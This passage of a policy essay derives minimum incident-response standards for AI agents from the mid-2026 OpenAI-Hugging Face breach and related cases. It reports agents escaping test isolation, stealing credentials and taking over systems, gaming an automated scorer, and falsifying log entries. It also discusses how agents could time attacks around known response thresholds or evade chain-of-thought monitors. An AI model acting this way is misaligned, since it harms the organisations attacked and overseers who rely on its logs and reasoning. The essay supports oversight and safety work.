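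The bigger problem is that the percentage comes from tests that differ from ordinary use. The institute had switched off the models' safety filters, which normally block dangerous requests, and had asked the agents to hack something. UK AISI says that these models are not commercially available in the configurations it tested, and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. The rate in ordinary use should therefore be much lower, but nobody has measured by how much. If it were a hundred times lower, a million runs would still include about 820 with unsanctioned actions, but if it were a million times lower, there would probably be none.

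Converting a rate per run into a rate per agent-hour also requires the length of each run. The attempts failed, so the tests provide no evidence of how much effort it takes to stop a successful one. UK AISI did have to work with GitHub, the software platform the agents reached, to remove what the agents left behind and notify users. It also planned an outside review of the incident by METR.

Other testers have published less. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, describes a test in which the made-up name of the target company matched a real website. Models stayed inside the simulation in the "vast majority" of runs and tried to reach the real website in "a handful of cases". Irregular's logs may contain both numbers, but readers can't calculate a rate from these phrases.

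### Few independent cases

If the seven cases in the table were independent and each had a known time to containment, a minimum set at the longest of those times would cover at least 65 percent of future incidents, with 95 percent confidence. If the cases had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide less information than two independent cases, and the lower bound on coverage would fall to 18 percent at the same confidence.

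The actual record is even smaller, because only three of the seven cases have both a start and a containment date. All three come from OpenAI's hacking tests between June 26 and July 20, on connected systems and partly with the same model, so they amount to roughly one independent measurement. One measurement guarantees coverage of only 5 percent of future incidents. For time to containment, the AI record is therefore about as strong a basis as the single fire at Browns Ferry was for the NRC.

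Several other cases share a cause. Irregular had left internet access enabled in its test, Anthropic described its tests as misconfigured, and UK AISI's agents could also reach the live internet. If testers fix this mistake, future incidents will be different, and the old cases will be of little use for estimating how often they will happen. OpenAI's agents had to find their own way out. Better isolation may make such escapes less common, but not necessarily less severe.

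The models change even faster than the tests. On July 25, 12 days after the breach ended, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model, which it had never meant to release. It also removed the package server from the environment where agents run. AI analysts must ask within a few weeks whether old incidents still apply, a question that nuclear analysts face over decades. A newer model might act faster, need less help from other agents or be better at avoiding detection.

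### What self-reporting leaves out

A breach enters this record only if someone notices it and decides to publish it. OpenAI linked its own alert to Hugging Face on July 20 partly because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and could match the stolen credentials. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, the link might have taken much longer to find. Companies that monitor their agents closely will also report more incidents, so OpenAI's prominence in the table is not evidence that its agents are the most dangerous.

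Early accounts also change. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI also added to its initial disclosure, for example by reporting limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that public reporting would fail if claims were changed silently, not if they were corrected with dates, as here. That is fair, but a database entry based on the July version would have recorded the wrong goal.

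The independent review helps only in part. OpenAI did not pay for it and gave the researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers state that, except where noted, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. They did not see or check OpenAI's own report before publication. They focused on July 7 to 13, so they did not review the missed warnings in May or OpenAI's response on July 19.

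According to The Decoder, METR wants deeper investigations to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned and whether particular training runs caused the behavior. These questions matter most for prevention. Setting a minimum for response also requires knowing when each alert came, when someone had authority to stop the agents, and how many people worked on the response.

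### The value of detailed logs

The case for relying on so few incidents is that each one is unusually well recorded. OpenAI's timeline lists about 70 events, nearly all timed to the minute, while the fire records behind the water minimums are far less precise. With logs, an investigator can measure how long each step of a breach took and ask what would have happened if the responders had acted an hour earlier. The timeline already shows that on July 19 the agents read the secrets, took over the host machine and created the account after the first alert.

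Logs also speed up analysis. Hugging Face used AI models to reconstruct the attack from 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers. Investigators could record the same details for minor incidents, which are more common than breaches, to collect more data on response times without waiting for an accident.

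This argument is strong for questions about how an incident unfolded. It does not help with how often incidents happen or how much the next one will differ, since 70 precise times from one breach describe only a single incident. AI agents may also be able to alter their own logs, a weakness that fire records lack. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. The changes were small, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than human investigators.

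## Minimum response capacities for AI incidents

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it expects staff to pause a suspicious run unless they can show within 30 minutes of a severe alert that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI gave no reason for choosing 30 minutes, and few comparable numbers exist. A regulator could set minimum standards for time to detection, time to containment, the number of agents a company can halt at once, log retention, trained staff on call and time to notify. So far lawmakers have dealt mainly with time to notify.

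### Legal deadlines for reporting

Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk AI system 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets the limit at 72 hours.

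Legislators wrote all three laws before the breaches of mid-2026, so these deadlines cannot come from the best-documented AI incidents. They look borrowed from earlier EU rules. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices also allows 15 days for a serious incident, ten for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. New York's 72-hour deadline matches the EU's for reporting a breach of personal data. The 15-day deadline is longer than the 11.7 days between the agents' first access to the internet in July and OpenAI's first steps to stop the tests.

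Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a limit of 24 hours. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The developer would then report any event that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, if it had claimed that its model cannot help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure and then found a user getting such help, it would have to report this even if no attack followed. The regime would therefore collect precursors as well as accidents.

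Ortega justifies the 24-hour deadline by comparing AI with other industries. US nuclear plants must notify the NRC within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. Laboratories have 24 hours to tell the National Institutes of Health that a genetically engineered organism has escaped, and aircraft operators must report accidents immediately. He argues that these industries are good models because the worst accident in each, as in AI, could kill thousands of people within months. That justifies similar caution, but how soon an agency needs to know depends on how fast an incident develops and what the agency can do about it. By Ortega's account, US authorities closed the national airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001. An agency able to act that quickly would need the report much sooner than 24 hours.

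His regime also covers only publicly released models, although most of the documented breaches of 2026 happened during tests. He notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the California and EU laws, similarly covers externally deployed models but only some internal uses.

### How much a deadline would have changed

All of these deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, so they don't limit how long detection takes. OpenAI first said that it learned in August of the June 18 breach of the Services Australia portal, implying a detection lag of 44 to 74 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents tabled in November that show OpenAI had logged the breach by August 12. Detection therefore took at most 55 days, and OpenAI waited at least another 29 before it emailed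 the agency. It attributed the wait to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

If the company had discovered the breach on August 12 and used all the time that each deadline allows, the agency would have heard at these times:

| Deadline after discovery | Notice, in days after the breach |
|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 84 |
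| 15 days | 70 |
| 72 hours | 58 |
| 24 hours | 56 |

Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours removes two weeks of the delay but leaves 55 days. The existing laws also probably would not have covered a case like this one. California's law, for example, counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The delay continued after OpenAI sent its email. The email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The department told the national cyber security center five days later. A 24-hour limit is therefore of little use without a contact who is available at any hour. Ortega's proposal includes one, modeled on the phone lines that the NRC and the US accident investigators already run. OpenAI published its own reporting framework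 on September 16, 2026, but set no numeric deadline for cases that affect an outside organization. The framework places them on a "Slow Track" and promises a first notice "as soon as possible".

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. Severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment themselves. OpenAI is also building tools that can halt runs by workload, agent or type of test, and that stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases as the end goal. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training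 and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had already improved their ability to spot the kinds of behavior that its investigation of the breach uncovered, so the monitors could easily take longer to flag something new.

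Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, a program that labels each action a model attempts in a test environment. If the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The time to containment is practically zero for attempts the classifier recognizes. Anthropic does not say how quickly the human must respond. It has also asked outside testers who use its models with reduced safeguards to check before every test that their environments are isolated, to confirm that each task can be solved, and to end any run that goes beyond its scope. Before the breaches, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had run.

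Both companies' commitments are voluntary, and neither has published results from practicing them. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed AI incidents at the Athens Roundtable, a policy conference that met in London that year. The summary in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* has a section titled "Response capacity exists on paper only", which describes untested plans and staff who trained too long ago to remember the procedure. The participants did not vote on these points, and the summary includes no company survey to support them. But OpenAI's experience fits the description. In June it had an incident response plan and staff on call, who let the tests continue after an alert.

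These are the numbers that the laws, companies and proposals provide for each quantity:

| Quantity | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Staff notified within 30 minutes of a flag (OpenAI's goal) | No reason given |
| Time to containment | Pause if 30 minutes of checking is inconclusive (OpenAI) | No reason given |
| Agents halted at once | No number | – |
| Log retention | Six months for high-risk systems (EU AI Act) | No incident cited |
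| Staff on call | Paging at all hours, no headcount (OpenAI) | No reason given |
| Time to notify | 2 to 15 days (EU), 24 hours or 15 days (California), 72 hours (New York), 24 hours (Ortega) | Same as, or modeled on, rules in other industries |

### Log retention from the longest detection lag

If a company deletes its logs before it discovers an incident, nobody can reconstruct what happened. The simplest minimum for log retention is the longest known detection lag plus the time an investigation takes. OpenAI published its report 38 days after the July 19 alert, which gives one measured investigation time. Adding that to the 55-day detection lag in the Services Australia breach gives 93 days.

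A longer lag is on record. Anthropic's earliest incident took place in April 2026, but the company did not begin reviewing its transcripts until July 23, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. That lag of 84 to 113 days raises the minimum to as much as 151 days. The EU's six-month requirement would cover this with about a month to spare, but it does not apply to research models in a developer's own tests.

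The answer also depends on what counts as an incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. This was a gap in protection, although no agent broke into anything. A regulator that wanted investigators to be able to check every chat from such a gap would need about 335 + 38 days, or slightly more than a year.

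The formula assumes that investigators need records only from the incident itself, but in the Hugging Face case they needed much older ones. The earliest event in OpenAI's timeline is an agent writing a file to the package server on April 20, 90 days before the alert and 128 days before the report. A retention period based only on the 12 days between the agents' return to the internet and the alert would have been 50 days, and investigators would have lost the earlier records.

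It also assumes that future lags will resemble past ones, and two lags are very little evidence. Even if they were independent, we could be 95 percent confident only that the longer one would cover at least 22 percent of future cases. Both lags also ended because a company went looking. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, and OpenAI found the Australian breach during a search for misaligned behavior. The lags therefore depend on when the companies decided to search, and an incident that nobody has searched for could already have a longer one. Losing logs is probably much worse than paying to store them, so keeping them for a year is easier to defend than the 93 days that the Australian case suggests. The main drawback of a longer period may be the risk to privacy when the logs contain customers' conversations.

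Logs are useful only if agents cannot change them. The 956 secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no case of an agent altering the records its monitors rely on, but a retention rule should still require a copy of the logs that the agents' systems cannot reach.

### Halting capacity from the largest event or from exposure

About 1,200 agents were in contact during the Hugging Face breach, the largest event on record. With a margin of 50 percent, a company would have to be able to halt 1,800 agents at once. Like TEPCO's design tsunami, this figure does not account for how large the next event could be. The 1,200 also depends on the response, because more agents joined for as long as nobody stopped them. The agents sent their messages over several days, so fewer may have been running at any one time.

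The alternative is to start from the number of agents exposed. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents at once on one platform. If 2.4 to 6 percent of them got in contact, as in OpenAI's tests, that would be 720 to 1,800 agents, close to the figure from the largest event. But if every agent on the platform could read a message board like the one in the breach, and 90 percent again joined an attack, 27,000 agents would take part.

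The estimate therefore varies by a factor of almost 40, depending on whether agents can reach one another. The number of agents running physically limits the size of an incident, as an oil tanker's cargo limits the size of a spill, and a regulator can use it without estimating the share of agents that would misbehave. The minimum would then be the number of agents on the shared infrastructure, and the company could lower it by dividing the platform into parts that cannot communicate.

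A minimum also needs a time limit. Halting 1,200 agents in 30 minutes means stopping 40 a minute, while halting 30,000 means stopping 1,000 a minute. Nobody can do that by hand, which is why OpenAI's planned tools stop whole categories of runs. Stopping all 30,000 agents for half an hour would lose 15,000 agent-hours of work, so companies will hesitate to do it on weak evidence. As with oil spills, a regulator could set several tiers, with automatic halts for single runs, a fast halt for one workload and a slower one for the whole platform.

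The minimum needs an up-to-date inventory of agents, not only a count, because a company can halt only the agents it knows about. In the July response, staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work with the research model's family, but another copy kept running until July 29.

### Time to containment from a postulated event

The AI record contains roughly one independent measurement of time to containment, too few for a statistical minimum. A regulator can instead do what reactor designers did with the largest pipe, and assume an event. The question is then how quickly the company must act for the event to do limited damage. The inequality for aircraft fires has the right form:

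*T*D + *T*P + *T*H ≤ *T*A

*T*D is the time to notify staff, *T*P the time they take to decide, *T*H the time to halt the agents, and *T*A the time until the agents do something that staff cannot easily undo. OpenAI's timeline provides several values for *T*A:

| What the agents did | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Uploaded a crafted file to Hugging Face, then received internal data (July 11) | 3 |
| Obtained an administrator token, then created an administrator account (June 26) | 13 |
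| Received Hugging Face's internal data, then posted stolen credentials to other agents (July 11) | 26 |
| Triggered an alert, then read 956 stored secrets (July 19) | 160 |

Under OpenAI's limits, *T*D and *T*P can each be 30 minutes, so an hour may pass before anyone starts to halt the agents. If the postulated event is the one on July 19, 100 minutes remain for the halt, but OpenAI took 334 minutes to begin it. For the other three events, the company would already be too late, even with as many staff as it could realistically have. For those events, only a control that blocks the action before it runs, like Anthropic's, can satisfy the inequality.

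This gives two minimums. A company would need automatic blocking for actions that take effect within minutes, and a human response in under 160 minutes for slower ones. Reactor designers also assumed that the most important single component would fail during the accident. The equivalent here is the chain-of-thought monitor missing the event or the first person paged not answering. If the system pages a second person after 15 minutes, the hour becomes 75 minutes, leaving 85 for the halt.

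The derivation assumes that the agents in the next incident work at the same speed, that an alert arrives as early as it did on July 19, and that the regulator has picked the right event. The last assumption failed at Three Mile Island, where a small leak caused the accident. The AI equivalent is the Australian breach, in which an agent looking for figures on medicine spending got around repeated blocks and set off no alarm for weeks. A limit of 160 minutes from the alert doesn't help in such a case. A regulator should also postulate a slow event, and could require automated review of every run within, say, seven days. If the review had recognized the problem, it would have cut the 55 days to seven.

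Halting the agents may not contain the incident either. On July 19, agents from a different model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access to the package server. Time to containment would have to include the time spent removing such material.

### Trained staff on call

OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams, but has not published how many people are on call. Covering one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Keeping one person on duty from each of the three teams would take 13 people, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Fewer would be needed if on-call staff could sleep between alerts.

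False alarms create the larger workload. Suppose monitors check a million runs a day and wrongly raise a severe alert in one run out of 100,000. Staff would receive ten false alerts a day and, at 30 minutes each, spend five hours on them. If the error rate were one in 1,000, they would need 500 hours a day, which requires about 21 people on duty at all times and 88 on the payroll. A regulator therefore can't judge whether a minimum headcount is adequate without knowing how often the monitors raise false alarms.

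In spring 2026, Anthropic's automated checks flagged faulty training environments faster than people could review and fix them. Some reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Tired staff working under a strict time limit might dismiss correct alerts in the same way. OpenAI's pause rule reduces this risk because staff must stop the run if they have not reached a conclusion in 30 minutes.

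### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

All three derivations borrow methods from other industries, mostly nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics in this literature point out that AI is software, which inspectors cannot count like uranium, that it changes much faster than nuclear technology, and that private companies have led its development. People also do not share a view of AI's dangers, as they did of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can tell which of its lessons are general.

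Much of this criticism concerns weapons and treaties. The difficulty of verifying another country's software matters less to a regulator that can inspect a company's logs. But two of the differences affect response minimums. Engineers can't calculate how long an agent needs to steal a password the way they can use decay heat to calculate how long a reactor core will stay covered with water. AI also develops so quickly that any measurement will go out of date sooner.

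Hatz argues that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they differ, because the comparison supplies concepts, warns of mistakes and widens the range of policies people consider. Copying a policy directly, however, requires close similarity. By that standard, it is reasonable to borrow the idea of a postulated accident and to learn from Three Mile Island. Copying the NRC's 24-hour deadline is much harder to defend, because that deadline suits the speed of a reactor accident and the authorities that respond to one.

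### When models change faster than the record

A minimum based on the agents of July 2026 could soon be too weak. OpenAI found that its agents probed their surroundings more often as a single training run progressed, so a rate measured in one month may be out of date the next. Anthropic reports that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehavior as severe as that in its incidents, and that monitoring becomes harder as models advance.

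One remedy is an expiry date, which the regulator can calculate. There are 160 minutes available, and notice and decision take an hour, so the rule works only while agents need more than 60 minutes to do the damage. They reach that point after about 17 months if their speed doubles every year, or after eight and a half months if it doubles every six months. The growth rate is a guess, but the regulator has to state one to calculate the date. The rule also has to specify what happens at expiry. If the requirement lapsed, companies would have the least protection when agents were fastest. A better default would be to prohibit the riskiest tests until the regulator renews the number.

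Another remedy is to tie capacity to the number of agents. Anthropic decided in April that its security had to "scale with the environment rather than operate at a fixed capacity". Halting capacity and staff can grow with the number of agents, but the time available to respond does not. The regulator could also weight agents by risk. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions of its commercial products. If others confirm this, 100 agents running this way might count as one agent in a test without safeguards.

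Precursor reports would make the record grow faster. Under a rule like Ortega's, extended to internal tests, the government would have heard in late May that agents had reached the internet, about six weeks before they regained access in July. It might not have recognized the report's importance, since OpenAI's own leaders did not. Agents may cross minor boundaries far more often than reactors lose power, so a regulator would need a threshold for reports, as the NRC has for precursors.

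### Agents that know the limit

An AI agent might behave differently if it knew the rule, whereas publishing the size of a water tank does not change how a fire burns. The agents in the Hugging Face breach read the published paper and code for their test to learn how it scored them. They concluded that the answer they already had was not enough, so some kept attacking for days. An agent that knew about a 30-minute rule could try to finish within 30 minutes, and human attackers who use AI could also plan around it.

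There is little evidence so far that agents deceive the people overseeing them, since in the Hugging Face breach they aimed their deception mainly at the automated scorer. But the monitors depend on agents writing down their reasoning honestly. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, which it tries to avoid because this could teach them to hide their thinking. A minimum for detection should therefore include at least one source that does not depend on reasoning text, such as the unusual requests to an account system that triggered the July 19 alert.

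Publishing the number that triggers a response can help agents avoid it. If a company reacts only when 100 agents are in contact, agents can keep to 99. Knowing that the company can halt every agent on its platform gives them nothing to exploit. Regulators can therefore publish the capacities they require and keep the triggers confidential. Log retention periods fall in between, because an agent could in principle leave material in storage for another to use after the logs are deleted.

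### Timed drills

Drills can supply the measurements that incidents do not. A company can start a harmless test event at a random time, such as an agent pretending to break out, and record how long staff take to notice, decide and halt. Because the times are random, the results are much closer to independent than real incidents are. As with diesel generators, 59 successes in a row would show with 95 percent confidence that staff meet the limit at least 95 percent of the time. At one drill a week, that takes a little over a year. Showing that staff meet the limit at least 90 percent of the time, with the same confidence, takes about seven months.

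The Athens participants also recommended regular drills, and they wanted companies to demonstrate their response capacity before releasing a high-risk system. Aviation's 90-second evacuation tests are misleading partly because passengers expect the order to leave. Staff should therefore not know when a drill is coming, and some drills should fall at night or on weekends. The drills should also halt real work, because a company that only simulates the halt will not discover the copies missing from its inventory.

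Drills measure the left side of the inequality, the time people and tools need to respond. Testers would have to measure separately, for each new model, how long agents take to do damage. The count of 59 also has to start again after a change to the monitoring tools.
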